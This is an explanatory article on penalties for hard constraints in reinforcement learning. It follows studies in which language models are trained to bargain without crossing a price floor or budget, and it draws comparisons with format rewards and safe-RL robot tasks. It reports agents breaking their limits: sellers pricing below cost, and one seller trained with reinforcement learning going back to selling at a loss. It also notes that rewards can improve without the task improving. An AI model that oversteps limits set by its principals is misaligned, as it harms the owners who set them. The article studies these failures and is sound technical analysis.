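# Penalties for breaking a hard floor in reinforcement learning: why violations can disappear long before the objective improves

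## What is a hard floor, and how does a penalty teach an agent to respect it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent normally has an objective to increase, such as profit, and often a limit it must never cross, such as a minimum price. That limit is a hard floor (the term also covers ceilings and safety limits), and an action or outcome that crosses it is a violation. Designers usually teach an agent to respect a floor by using a penalty, which either subtracts from the reward when a violation occurs or replaces the normal reward with a bad one.

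In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a penalty of this kind to train a language model as a seller. One product is a stroller caddy, a small bag that hangs from a pushchair. The caddy cost the seller $18.75 and has a public list price of $34.99. Three simulated buyers want it, each with a budget the seller cannot see. The seller may send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer, so it cannot send three to every buyer. In each message it proposes a price, accepts a buyer's standing bid or quits.

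The model acts as a seller whose objective is profit and whose floor is its cost, $18.75. Its written instructions state the cost, the ban on selling below it and the full scoring rule, including the penalty. Training therefore has to make the model follow a rule it can already read, rather than discover the floor by breaking it.

### The seller's reward

An episode is one complete attempt at the task, in this case one negotiation from the opening bids to a deal, a walk-away or the last message. The reward is the number that the episode earns. Liu and colleagues compute it like this:

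- for a deal at or above cost, min{1, (price − cost)/(list price − cost)}
- for no deal, 0
- for a violation, −1

The fraction in the first line is the surplus share, the part of the available gain that the seller captures. For the caddy, the available gain is $34.99 − $18.75 = $16.24. The "min" caps the reward at 1, so a sale above list price earns no extra reward.

| Outcome | Calculation | Reward |
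|---|---|---|
| Deal at $32.50 | 13.75 / 16.24 | 0.847 |
| Deal at $19.00 | 0.25 / 16.24 | 0.015 |
| Walking away | none | 0 |
| Sale at $18.00 | below cost | −1 |

Both deals come from real negotiations. The model closed at $19.00 before training and at $32.50 after it. In each negotiation, the buyer bid $18.00 and the seller turned it down.

Near the floor, a sale below cost loses far more reward than a sale above cost gains. If the formula for ordinary deals continued below cost, a sale at $18.00 would score −0.75/16.24, or about −0.046. The actual penalty is more than twenty times that. A sale at exactly $18.75 scores 0 and a sale at $18.74 scores −1, so that one-cent drop lowers the reward by as much as dropping from list price to cost. The difference in reward between walking away and closing at $19.00 is only 0.015.

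Proposing a price below cost triggers the penalty, even if no buyer accepts, and ends the episode immediately. The same −1 applies when the seller addresses a buyer who has already dropped out or breaks the required message format. A negative average reward therefore does not prove that the seller is pricing below cost, and Liu and colleagues track below-cost errors separately.

A program can check all of this by parsing the message and comparing two numbers. Such rewards are called verifiable. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes training on them as a popular approach for language models in mathematics and coding, where outcomes are easy to check.

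### How the scores change the agent

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one), and these determine the probability of every message it might send. The program then samples a message, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same seller facing the same bids might therefore ask for $22.00 in one episode and $17.00 in the next. The algorithm learns from this variation because it only gets scores for actions the policy has tried.

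The basic idea of the policy-gradient method, according to Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation*, is to collect an episode with the current policy, then raise the probabilities of the actions taken if the return was high and lower them if it was low. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same cycle for language models, which generate answers, receive scores and are adjusted slightly before the next batch. One round of collecting episodes and adjusting the policy is called an update step.

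Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example in which a policy has four actions with equal internal scores, so each has probability 0.25. The policy samples the first action and earns a reward of +1. The gradient, meaning the direction in which the algorithm moves the internal scores, is then +0.75 for the first action and −0.25 for each of the others. In general, the gradient for the sampled action is the reward multiplied by one minus that action's probability, and the gradient for every other action is the reward multiplied by minus that action's probability.

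If the reward is −1 instead, the signs flip, giving −0.75 for the action the agent took and +0.25 for each of the other three. A penalty moves probability from the offending action to the alternatives without indicating which of them are good.

In the original example, however, every action earns +1, so the first action gets a boost even though the others would have done just as well. Practical algorithms deal with this by subtracting an average from each reward. The result, called the advantage, is positive for an episode that beat the average and negative for one that fell short.

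In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the average comes from several attempts the policy makes at the same task. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the formula as the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues used groups of eight, with a related loss function called CISPO.

Suppose eight attempts at selling the caddy produce two offers below cost, three walk-aways and three deals at $19.00. (The mix is invented, the rewards are the real ones.) The mean reward is −0.244 and the standard deviation is 0.436. By the GRPO formula the advantages are:

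| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offer below cost (2) | −1 | −1.73 |
| Walking away (3) | 0 | +0.56 |
| Deal at $19.00 (3) | 0.015 | +0.59 |

Walking away earns nothing but still scores well above the group's average, because the two violations pull that average down. A deal at $19.00 scores only slightly higher. Nearly all of the signal in this group therefore teaches the agent to stay above cost rather than to sell well.

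GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains. If an episode ends in a violation, the seller's polite greeting is penalised as much as the illegal price, and only repetition over many episodes separates the two. When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a group of eight walk-aways or eight violations leaves the policy unchanged.

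### What "never" means

An owner who says "don't sell below $18.75" could have several different things in mind.

The owner might have a soft preference, meaning that a violation is acceptable if it brings enough benefit in return. Someone clearing out a warehouse may be happy to lose 75 cents on a caddy if the sale frees up a shelf, and a reward of −0.046 for the $18.00 sale would suit that preference quite well.

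The owner might instead want to limit losses on average. The standard formalism for this is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step yields a reward and a "cost" (a measure of damage, not the purchase price). *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states the task as maximising expected total reward while keeping expected total cost under a threshold. If the threshold is an average loss of ten cents per negotiation, the seller could sell the caddy for $18.00 in one negotiation out of eight, lose 9.4 cents on average, and still comply. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, object to average limits because even the best policy under such a limit can violate the condition in individual episodes. They call the average limit "soft", but it differs from a preference because it limits expected total damage, whereas a preference sets a penalty for each violation.

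A hard floor allows no such budget. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the corresponding problem as one in which every step must satisfy the constraint. *Saute RL* (2022) requires the agent to stay within the limit "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, which is much stronger than meeting it on average. For the seller, even one sale at $18.00 in a thousand negotiations is a failure.

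The owner wants a prohibition, but the reward contains −1, a finite penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. The survey places soft penalties among the methods that steer a policy towards safe behaviour by the end of training, rather than those that also keep it safe during training. Designers can use other penalties, including weights that rise for as long as violations continue, but all of them influence the policy through the score.

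### Penalty or filter

A designer can also block the forbidden action instead of teaching the agent to avoid it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a safety filter as a mechanism that monitors the system, keeps a safe fallback policy in reserve and steps in when the intended action looks dangerous. A simple filter for the seller could discard any message with a price under $18.75 and sample another one, which would keep violations at zero from the first episode.

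Liu and colleagues use both devices. They penalize the seller for setting prices below cost. For the buyers, whose limit is their budget, the environment intercepts any bid over budget and makes the buyer sample again. No over-budget bid ever reaches the seller, but that is evidence only that the interception works, not that the buyers have learned restraint.

Masking an invalid action affects the gradient differently from penalizing it. Huang and Ontañón apply a mask, a filter that sets the probability of an invalid action to practically zero before sampling. If the third action is invalid in the earlier example of a policy with four equally likely actions, masking it raises the probability of each of the others to 0.33. After a reward of +1 for the first action, the gradient is +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Because the masked action's gradient is zero, its internal score doesn't change and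 the policy learns nothing about it. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) draws the same contrast for factory scheduling, where a masked action receives no gradient but a sampled action that turns out badly has its score pushed down.

Agents trained with a mask can do much worse once it is removed. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 possible actions, many of them invalid at any given moment. With their strongest baseline architecture, agents trained with a mask scored 45.6 with the mask on and −0.9 when it was removed. Agents trained without a mask scored 43.9. Those agents learned from the consequences of invalid moves, which need not have included an explicit penalty, so the result compares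 masking with learning from experience in general. Huang and Ontañón found a milder decline in a small strategy game. On the largest map, their agents kept a return of about 17 out of 40 after losing the mask, but made about 150 invalid unit selections per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

The policy may therefore still choose unsafe actions, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) concludes that this kind of filter must stay active after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier control studies in which a policy with no information about its filter kept attempting unsafe actions. Some designers also train the policy to avoid such actions. In one variant of shielding, the agent receives a penalty for each action the shield blocks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action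 Shields* (2026) adds a training term that moves the policy towards actions its filter would allow.

One large advantage of filters is that they don't need violations to work. An agent can learn from a penalty only after a violation, so the seller has to offer the caddy below cost before it can learn not to. That is harmless with simulated buyers, but it may be unacceptable for a robot working next to people.

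A penalty can eliminate violations without teaching the agent to do its task well. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments on a 10-by-10 map, agents with no penalty made roughly 190 invalid unit selections per game and collected almost nothing, with an average return of 0.25. A penalty of 0.01 per invalid action reduced those selections to zero but raised the return only to 0.50, while agents with a mask that blocked invalid actions reached 40.

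Liu and colleagues' seller eventually learned to bargain, but its progress followed the same order. Violations almost vanished within about a dozen update steps, long before the surplus share rose sharply. The size of the penalty may explain this, but so may the fact that an agent can avoid a violation in many ways and earn a high profit in only a few. The absence of violations also doesn't show that the agent has learned to take its costs into account. A seller that answers every bid with "$34.99" and never accepts anything lower will not cross the floor, even if it ignores what the caddy cost.

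## What happened when language models were trained to bargain within a price limit?

Three studies published in 2026 used reinforcement learning to train language models to bargain over consumer goods without crossing a private price limit. The contrast between respecting the limit and making a profit was sharpest for a model selling a stroller caddy. Liu and colleagues report that it priced below cost in about 25% of episodes at the start of training and in about 0.5% after 12 update steps. Its share of the surplus stayed near 0.07 through step 27, then rose to about 0.68 by step 72.

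In the other two studies, however, a buyer with the same kind of penalty learned part of its objective about as early as it learned to stay within its limit, and a seller with no direct penalty went back to selling at a loss.

### A seller facing three buyers

Liu and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an Alibaba language model with about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They took products from a dataset of 930 Amazon listings, using 802 for training and holding out 128 for testing. At each update step, the seller negotiated 512 times, eight times for each of 64 products.

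In every episode, one buyer can pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and another 100–115%. The environment shuffles these budgets among the buyers, and all three open with a bid of 25–30% of list price regardless of budget, so the seller can't tell from the opening bids who is rich. The poorest buyer can pay at most $19.24 for the caddy, 49 cents above the seller's cost, while the richest can pay the full list price. To earn a high profit, the seller has to work out which buyer will keep raising its bid.

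Respecting the price floor is much easier than bargaining well. The seller is given its cost in the instructions and the reminder "do not sell below this" after every turn. The untrained model still broke the rule in about one training episode in four.

Liu and colleagues divide the training into three phases, with boundaries at about steps 12 and 30.

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 12 | Step 30 | Step 72 |
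|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a price below cost | 25% | 0.5% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Episodes that end in a deal | – | 46% | 62% | about 81% (implied by the reward) |
| Surplus share in those deals | 0.05 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.07–0.15 | 0.68 |
| Deals that go to the richest buyer | chance level | chance level | 56% | 97% |
| Buyers contacted per episode | – | 2.30 | 2.05 | 2.55 |
| Average reward | −0.27 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

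During the first 12 steps, the seller learned to stop pricing below cost but improved little otherwise. The average reward rose by 0.27, nearly all of it because the penalties disappeared, since a score of −1 in 25% of episodes lowers the average by 0.25. Someone watching only the reward would have mistaken this rise for better selling.

Between steps 12 and 30, the seller closed more deals, mainly by concentrating its messages on fewer buyers. It accepted whatever bid came closest, at prices barely above cost, which was still better than walking away.

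Liu and colleagues give different figures for the surplus share before its climb (0.05, 0.07 and 0.15), all far below 0.68. The average reward helps reconcile them. Once violations are rare, the reward is roughly the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share, so a reward of 0.07 with a deal rate of 0.62 implies a surplus share of about 0.11 at step 30. A share near 0.07 at step 27 and slightly above 0.1 at step 30 would fit both the text and the reward.

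After step 30, the surplus share and the rate of closing with the richest buyer rose together. Liu and colleagues attribute both increases to a single skill in which the seller asks several buyers for the full list price, watches who raises their bid, and closes with that buyer. Before selling the caddy for $32.50, the trained seller told the buyer that it couldn't accept less than list price. The untrained seller made its $19.00 sale after writing to only one buyer, although another had $40.11 to spend.

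"Chance level" for the richest buyer is probably closer to one half than to one third. The poorest buyer can rarely pay more than the seller's cost, so a seller that picks at random among the buyers who can afford the item usually has only two to choose from. The 56% at step 30 was therefore little better than chance, and the untrained model had already reached 57% on the test products.

The final test consisted of two negotiations for each of the 128 products that the seller had never seen. The untrained model priced below cost in 14.8% of these 256 episodes, noticeably less often than at the start of training. The trained seller never priced below cost, and it closed a deal in 82.8% of episodes, with a surplus share of 0.70. The richest buyer got 99.5% of its deals. The absence of violations is good evidence of a low violation rate but weaker evidence of a zero rate, because a seller that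 broke the rule in 1% of negotiations would still complete 256 without a violation about one time in thirteen.

Liu and colleagues also tested models that had no training on this task, and those that respected the floor did not necessarily bargain well. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with its reasoning set to high, never priced below cost but captured a surplus share of only 0.18. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B captured 0.16 in its legal deals and priced below cost in 35.9% of episodes. GPT-5.1 contacted 2.94 of the three buyers on average, more than the trained seller did, but it could not interpret their replies and closed with the richest buyer in just 38% of its deals.

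### Does the choice of scale create the contrast?

The seller's two curves look very different on a graph, but their speeds are fairly close when measured in percentage points. The violation rate fell by 2.0 points per step over the first 12 steps, and the share of deals with the richest buyer rose by 1.4 points per step between steps 30 and 60. Percentages can mislead because a rate that starts at 25% can fall by at most 25 points, and a fall from 2% to 1% looks trivial even though it halves the number of violations.

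Log-odds are better for comparing changes in probabilities near zero with changes in the middle of the range. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. They are 0 at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. On this scale, a fall from 2% to 1% is a change of 0.70, while a fall from 50% to 49% is a change of only 0.04.

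For the seller's violations, the calculation runs as follows:

- at step 0, ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10
- at step 12, ln(0.005/0.995) = −5.29
- change per step, 4.19/12 = 0.35

The same arithmetic gives the speed of the two skills that Liu and colleagues report as rates:

| Behaviour | Steps | Change in rate | Change in log-odds | Size of change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing below cost | 0–12 | 25% to 0.5% | −1.10 to −5.29 | 4.19/12 = 0.35 |
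| Closing with the richest buyer | 30–60 | 56% to 97% | 0.24 to 3.48 | 3.24/30 = 0.11 |
| Closing any deal | 12–30 | 46% to 62% | −0.16 to 0.49 | 0.65/18 = 0.04 |

Violations changed about three times as fast as the richest-buyer rate and about ten times as fast as the deal rate. The contrast therefore does not come from the choice of scale, though it is larger in log-odds than in percentage points.

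However, log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in a rate near zero, and 0.5% of 512 episodes is only two or three violations. A single violation at step 12 would give a speed of 0.43 per step, and six would give 0.28. Starting from the 14.8% that Liu and colleagues measured on the test products, instead of 25%, gives 0.30. All of these speeds are well above 0.11.

The choice of steps also makes the slower skills look faster, because the table measures each skill only over the period in which it improved. If the richest-buyer rate was near 56% from the start, it improved by an average of about 0.05 per step over the first 60 steps, less than a sixth of the speed at which violations fell.

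Surplus share doesn't strictly belong in this comparison because it is an average fraction of a gain, not the probability of an event. If we apply the formula anyway, we get about 0.07 per step from step 27 to step 72, similar to the other skills. In percentage points, surplus share rose by about 1.4 per step over that period, compared with 2.0 for violations.

For this seller, the difference in timing may matter more than the difference in speed. Violations started to fall immediately, whereas the surplus share barely moved for 27 steps and then rose at a respectable pace. Most of the contrast visible on an ordinary graph comes from that late start rather than from a gradual climb.

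All of these numbers come from one training run. Liu and colleagues report standard errors for the variation between test episodes, but these don't measure how much the results would differ in a second run with different random choices. In another run, the seller might learn its strategy at step 20 or step 50. The threefold difference in speed is suggestive, but its stability across runs is still unknown.

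### A buyer with a budget

An earlier experiment is close to a second run with the roles reversed. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model as a buyer whose hard limit was its budget. They used the same products, 512 episodes per update step (which they call an iteration) and the GRPO algorithm. The buyer negotiated with one seller, an untrained copy of the same model, and could send at most six messages.

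The buyer's reward for a deal is how far the price is below its budget, divided by the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Like the seller, it scores 0 without a deal and −1 for crossing the limit or breaking the format.

One test product is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer has $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the available gain is $32.76. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and then offered its entire $56, which the seller accepted, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne at that price for a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79.

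Over-budget offers fell to zero within the first few iterations and stayed near zero for the rest of the run, similar to the seller's result. But the buyer also learned to bargain more profitably right away. Its opening offers, typically close to its budget before training, dropped steeply over the first 12 iterations, and it captured more of the available gain in the deals it closed.

The contrast between limit and objective is less clear here because one component of good bargaining, a low opening offer, improved during roughly the same period that violations declined. Liu and colleagues give no iteration-by-iteration figures for either change, so we can't compare how fast the two changes happened in log-odds.

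The two changes may also have the same cause. A buyer that opens at $10 instead of $50 is much further from its $56 limit, so it is less likely to cross it during the next few messages. Both the penalty and the profit reward push this buyer towards lower offers. Some of the fall in violations may therefore have been a by-product of greedier bargaining, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the penalty.

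Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer entered what Liu and colleagues call a deadlock. Its opening offers reached their lowest point of early training, but it had not yet learned to persuade sellers to accept them. As a result, conversations grew longer, sellers refused to agree, and the deal rate fell to its lowest level of the run.

The average reward stopped rising but did not collapse, because a few very good deals can make up for many failures. Suppose, with invented closing rates, that a buyer insists on $30 for the cologne and succeeds three times in ten, for an average reward of 0.3 × 0.79, or 0.24. A buyer that settles for $46 earns only 10/32.76, or 0.31, per deal, but if it succeeds eight times in ten, it also averages 0.24. Neither the average reward nor the violation rate, which remained close to zero throughout the deadlock, would distinguish these two buyers.

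From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer raised its opening offers a little and began to close more deals. After iteration 30 it lowered them again, but the deal rate held at around 90% while the conversations became longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. The buyer learned to open low within 12 iterations but needed 30 or more to close deals reliably with low offers. Grouping both skills under "the objective" hides this difference, and the early progress in opening low resembles the early fall in violations.

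In some episodes, no deal was possible because the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget. The best available reward in these episodes is 0, and the buyer averaged −0.438 at the start of training. No episode can score below −1, so at least 43.8% of these negotiations must have ended with a negative score. Across all the test negotiations, the untrained buyer went over budget in only 10.35%. The comparison is rough because format errors also score −1, but it suggests that the buyer broke its limit mostly when no deal within its budget was possible. By the end of training, its average in these episodes had risen towards 0, so it had learned to leave without buying.

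On the test products, training reduced the share of episodes with over-budget offers from 10.35% to 0.10%. The surplus share rose from 0.24 to 0.84 and the deal rate from 73% to 92%. When Liu and colleagues instructed the seller to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer went over budget more often, in 1.17% of episodes, compared with 36.7% for the untrained buyer.

The three buyers that the caddy seller faced during training were copies of the buyer from the buyer experiment after 60 iterations. The seller therefore had to learn to get high prices from opponents with extensive practice at paying as little as possible, which may explain some of its slow progress on surplus share. Weaker buyers could have made high prices easier to discover, whereas the seller can respect its floor whatever the buyers do.

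The two experiments have most of their authors in common and used the same starting model, products and learning rate. Violations fell early in both, which makes a fluke of one run less likely but doesn't show that the same would happen with other models or training methods. The buyer and seller results each come from a single run.

### A reward with no direct penalty for selling at a loss

Liu and colleagues used a penalty of −1 in both experiments. They did not test other sizes, such as −0.1 or −10, or train without a penalty, so their results don't show whether the size of the penalty explains how quickly violations disappeared.

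Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a run without the penalty in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to negotiate as either buyer or seller. Each model first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played both sides, and then trained against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning with GRPO.

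The reward is the sum of four components: up to 1 point for the surplus share, and up to 0.5 points each for well-formed messages, commands that run correctly, and consistent bargaining. A seller is inconsistent if, for example, it accepts a worse price than one it previously refused. Selling below cost does not reduce the consistency score, and it earns 0 for surplus share, the same as walking away.

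Bergemann and colleagues give the example of a used laptop that the seller values at $1,100 and for which the buyer will pay at most $850, so no price suits both. If the seller accepts $800, it loses $300, but its reward for surplus share is 0, the same as if it had left. This part of the reward therefore gives the seller no reason to prefer leaving.

In about 65% of the scenarios, by contrast, a profitable deal is possible, and closing can earn up to 1 point while leaving earns 0. Training therefore encourages the seller to close deals whenever a profit is available, but does almost nothing to discourage closing when every possible deal is a loss.

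Bergemann and colleagues tested each model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Each violation rate in the table comes from 400 negotiations in which no mutually profitable deal existed. The deal rates and surplus shares come from 400 other negotiations, against GPT-4.1, in which such a deal did exist. The second opponent, OpenAI's o3-mini, was not used in training.

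| Seller | Stage | Sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 | Sold at a loss to o3-mini | Deal rate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Untrained | 4.00% | 4.00% | 80.0% | 0.33 |
| 8B | After imitation | 0.50% | 0.25% | 70.3% | 0.61 |
| 8B | After reinforcement learning | 4.00% | 6.50% | 78.3% | 0.32 |
| 14B | Untrained | 0.00% | 0.25% | 97.3% | 0.39 |
| 14B | After imitation | 0.25% | 0.25% | 49.3% | 0.58 |
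| 14B | After reinforcement learning | 0.25% | 0.00% | 99.0% | 0.40 |

Imitation training alone, with no penalty, cut the number of sales the 8B seller made at a loss to GPT-4.1 from 16 in 400 to 2. Reinforcement learning then raised the number back to 16. With o3-mini as the buyer, the number fell from 16 to 1 after imitation and rose to 26 after reinforcement learning.

The violations returned too often to be explained by chance in the sampling of negotiations. The evidence that the fully trained 8B seller was worse than the untrained one is much weaker, because a difference between 16 and 26 in 400 could easily be chance. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the habit of closing deals had a stronger effect against an unfamiliar opponent, which is possible but needs more data.

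A seller's violation rate depends on who is buying. In a separate comparison of models without this training, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of no-profit scenarios on average across five buyers, but in 11.5% against OpenAI's o3, an aggressive bargainer.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward, arguing that imitation taught the sellers to hold out for good terms and reinforcement learning then taught them to close deals. The deal rates support this explanation, since the 14B seller closed fewer than half of its profitable negotiations after imitation and nearly all of them after reinforcement learning.

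The 14B seller is the main difficulty for this explanation. Under the same reward, its tendency to close deals became even stronger than the 8B seller's, yet it almost never sold at a loss when no profitable deal existed, so an incentive to close deals was evidently not enough by itself to produce violations. Perhaps the larger model was better at telling a bad deal from a good one, but the two training runs differed in more than model size. Bergemann and colleagues updated all the parameters of the 8B model and under 1% of those of the 14B model. They also gave the 14B model a penalty one-tenth as strong for drifting from its imitation-trained starting point.

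Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning undid much of what the models had learned from imitation. Afterward, both sellers were close to their untrained versions in surplus share and deal rate and, against GPT-4.1, in how often they sold at a loss. This would explain why the 8B seller went back to selling at a loss, as it had before any training, while the 14B seller, which originally had no such habit, did not.

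The comparison with the penalised agents is even looser. The caddy seller was a larger model with no imitation stage. It was trained with the CISPO loss instead of GRPO and faced Qwen buyers instead of GPT-4.1. The budget-limited buyer used GRPO, but it also differed in model and opponent. Neither agent had a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Any of these differences could have affected the violations.

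Bergemann and colleagues also describe the order in which the models gained skills during reinforcement learning, which resembles the caddy seller's phases. The models learned the message format in steps 1–20 and began to stay within their price limits in steps 20–40, when violations fell from over 30% to under 5%. They developed bargaining strategy in steps 40–58. If this account is right, violations can fall before bargaining improves even without a direct penalty.

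But these figures are hard to reconcile with the test results. The imitation-trained 8B seller violated its limit in at most 0.50% of the no-profit scenarios, and reinforcement learning started from that model, so a rate above 30% at step 20 is surprising. The difference might come from more random sampling during training or a different way of counting violations, but Bergemann and colleagues explain neither and show no curve. The test results are more reliable because they come with exact rates and a known number of negotiations.

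Bergemann and colleagues call their training experiment a pilot study. They propose, but have not tested, adding an explicit penalty for deals beyond the price limit and using a training schedule that establishes compliance before rewarding profit.

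## Does the same order of learning appear outside bargaining?

The same order appears when language models train on mathematics problems. They learn to format their answers within a few update steps but keep improving at the mathematics for longer. Simulated robots often learn in the reverse order, first collecting rewards while breaking their safety limits and only later learning to stay within those limits. In some training runs, they learn to do neither.

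### Format rules in mathematics

A model trained on mathematics problems usually has to present its answer in a fixed format so that a program can find and check it. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested how much a model gains from learning this format alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with several rewards. One reward gave 1 point only for a correct answer, and another gave 1 point for any answer in the correct format, right or wrong.

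These two rewards raised accuracy almost equally for about 15 update steps, during which the model made about 85% of its total improvement. Accuracy under the format reward then barely changed through step 100.

The final gap was small for this model. Its average score on three sets of problems rose from 36.6% to 53.0% with the correctness reward and to 51.6% with the format reward. The gap was larger for other models. A Mistral model rose from 23.6% to 32.9% with the correctness reward but only to 27.7% with the format reward, less than half the gain.

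A separate test on 500 problems distinguishes better formatting from better mathematics. The last column below is the second column divided by the first, assuming that badly formatted answers count as wrong.

| Training | Correct format | Correct answer | Correct among well-formatted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

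If accuracy among well-formatted answers had stayed at 70.7%, better formatting alone would have raised the overall score from 61.7% to 68.1%. That gain is about three quarters of the improvement under the format reward, so most of the apparent early progress in mathematics probably came from answers that the checker could now parse.

The correctness reward has no format component, yet it raised format compliance almost as much, because an unreadable answer earns no reward. Over that run's 100 steps, compliance rose by 1.02 in log-odds and accuracy by 0.57. This difference is in the same direction as the caddy seller's but smaller.

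Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GHPO*, rewarded correct answers and correct format together, with the answer counting twice as much. Format compliance came close to its maximum early in training and stayed there. Accuracy remained further from its maximum because many problems were too hard for the model, Qwen2.5-7B. Even later in training, it failed all eight attempts on about 60% of the problems. When all eight attempts fail, the model gets no signal about how to solve the problem, but it can still learn the format if some attempts follow it and others don't.

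A format rule resembles a hard floor because a program can give a yes-or-no check of whether a model followed it, and a model can follow it without being good at the task. In GRPO, adding a point for the correct format is equivalent to deducting a point for the wrong one. The two schemes differ by 1 for every response, which shifts the group's average by 1 too and leaves the advantages the same.

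But breaking a format rule doesn't help a model solve a problem, whereas a seller that drops its price below cost may win a buyer it would otherwise lose. A price floor also requires much stricter compliance. A compliance rate of 96.3% is respectable for formatting, but a seller with that rate would break its floor 37 times in a thousand negotiations.

### Robots that have to pass the hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a room that contains dangerous areas, fragile vases or moving objects. Each time step with an unsafe contact normally adds 1 to the episode's cost. The layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

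In bargaining, a seller moves away from its floor by asking for more money, but a robot heading for its goal moves in among the hazards. A robot that is getting better at its task may therefore commit more violations than one that hardly moves.

Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a common learning algorithm, which ignored costs in this test, with a version that used a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The multiplier is a penalty weight that rises while the agent is over its cost limit and falls while it is under. This version maximises f − λg, where f is the agent's expected return and g is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit.

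Across 18 tasks, adding the multiplier to PPO left 3% of its excess cost and 24% of its return. Another method, Constrained Policy Optimization, left 59% of the excess cost and 78% of the return. These results are from the end of training, so they don't show whether violations fell before the return improved, but they do show that an agent can finish training where the caddy seller was at step 12, with few violations and poor performance on its objective.

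Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, recorded the order itself in a set of tasks based on the video game Doom. In one of them, Remedy Rush, the agent earns rewards for picking up health items and a cost of 1 for each harmful item. Maps of the agent's movements show how its behaviour changed over 100 million time steps:

1. It moved at random and kept running into walls.
2. It learned to get around and collected high rewards, at a high cost.
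3. It restricted its movements, which brought the cost under the limit.
4. It learned to collect more health items while keeping the cost low.

The objective therefore improved before the violations fell. An agent stuck against a wall presumably picks up few items of either kind, so there are few violations for a penalty to reduce. Once the agent can move, both reward and cost go up.

The type of penalty may also have contributed. This agent's penalty was adaptive, growing when cost exceeded its limit, so the agent could learn to collect rewards before the penalty became large. The caddy seller faced the full −1 penalty from the first episode.

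Tomilin and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost directly from the reward. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, that agent finished with an average reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02, compared with 53.16 and 68.27 for an agent that ignored costs. It avoided the harmful items by collecting almost nothing. This doesn't always happen, since on the easiest level the agent with the same fixed penalty finished with a reward of 28.21 and a cost of 6.75. Still, the difference between robots and bargainers could be partly due to the penalty and not only the task.

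Adaptive penalties also make violations come back. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that a standard multiplier accumulates past violations. It grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls to the limit. The agent becomes more cautious than necessary, the multiplier shrinks, and the agent starts taking risks again. They made the penalty also respond to the current excess and its rate of change.

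*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) plots reward, multiplier and violations side by side, and shows that the standard multiplier oscillates while a modified one reaches the safety limit significantly faster. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a different controller for the same problem. When the multiplier oscillates, a low violation rate at one moment may only mean that the agent is in a cautious phase.

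Sometimes neither the cost nor the return reaches an acceptable level. A simulated car in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) had a cost limit of 25 per episode and a standard multiplier. Its average cost was 40.1 after one million time steps and 43.0 after two million, while its return was 0.5 and 0.9. Even meeting this limit would not mean respecting a hard floor, because the limit applies only to average cost.

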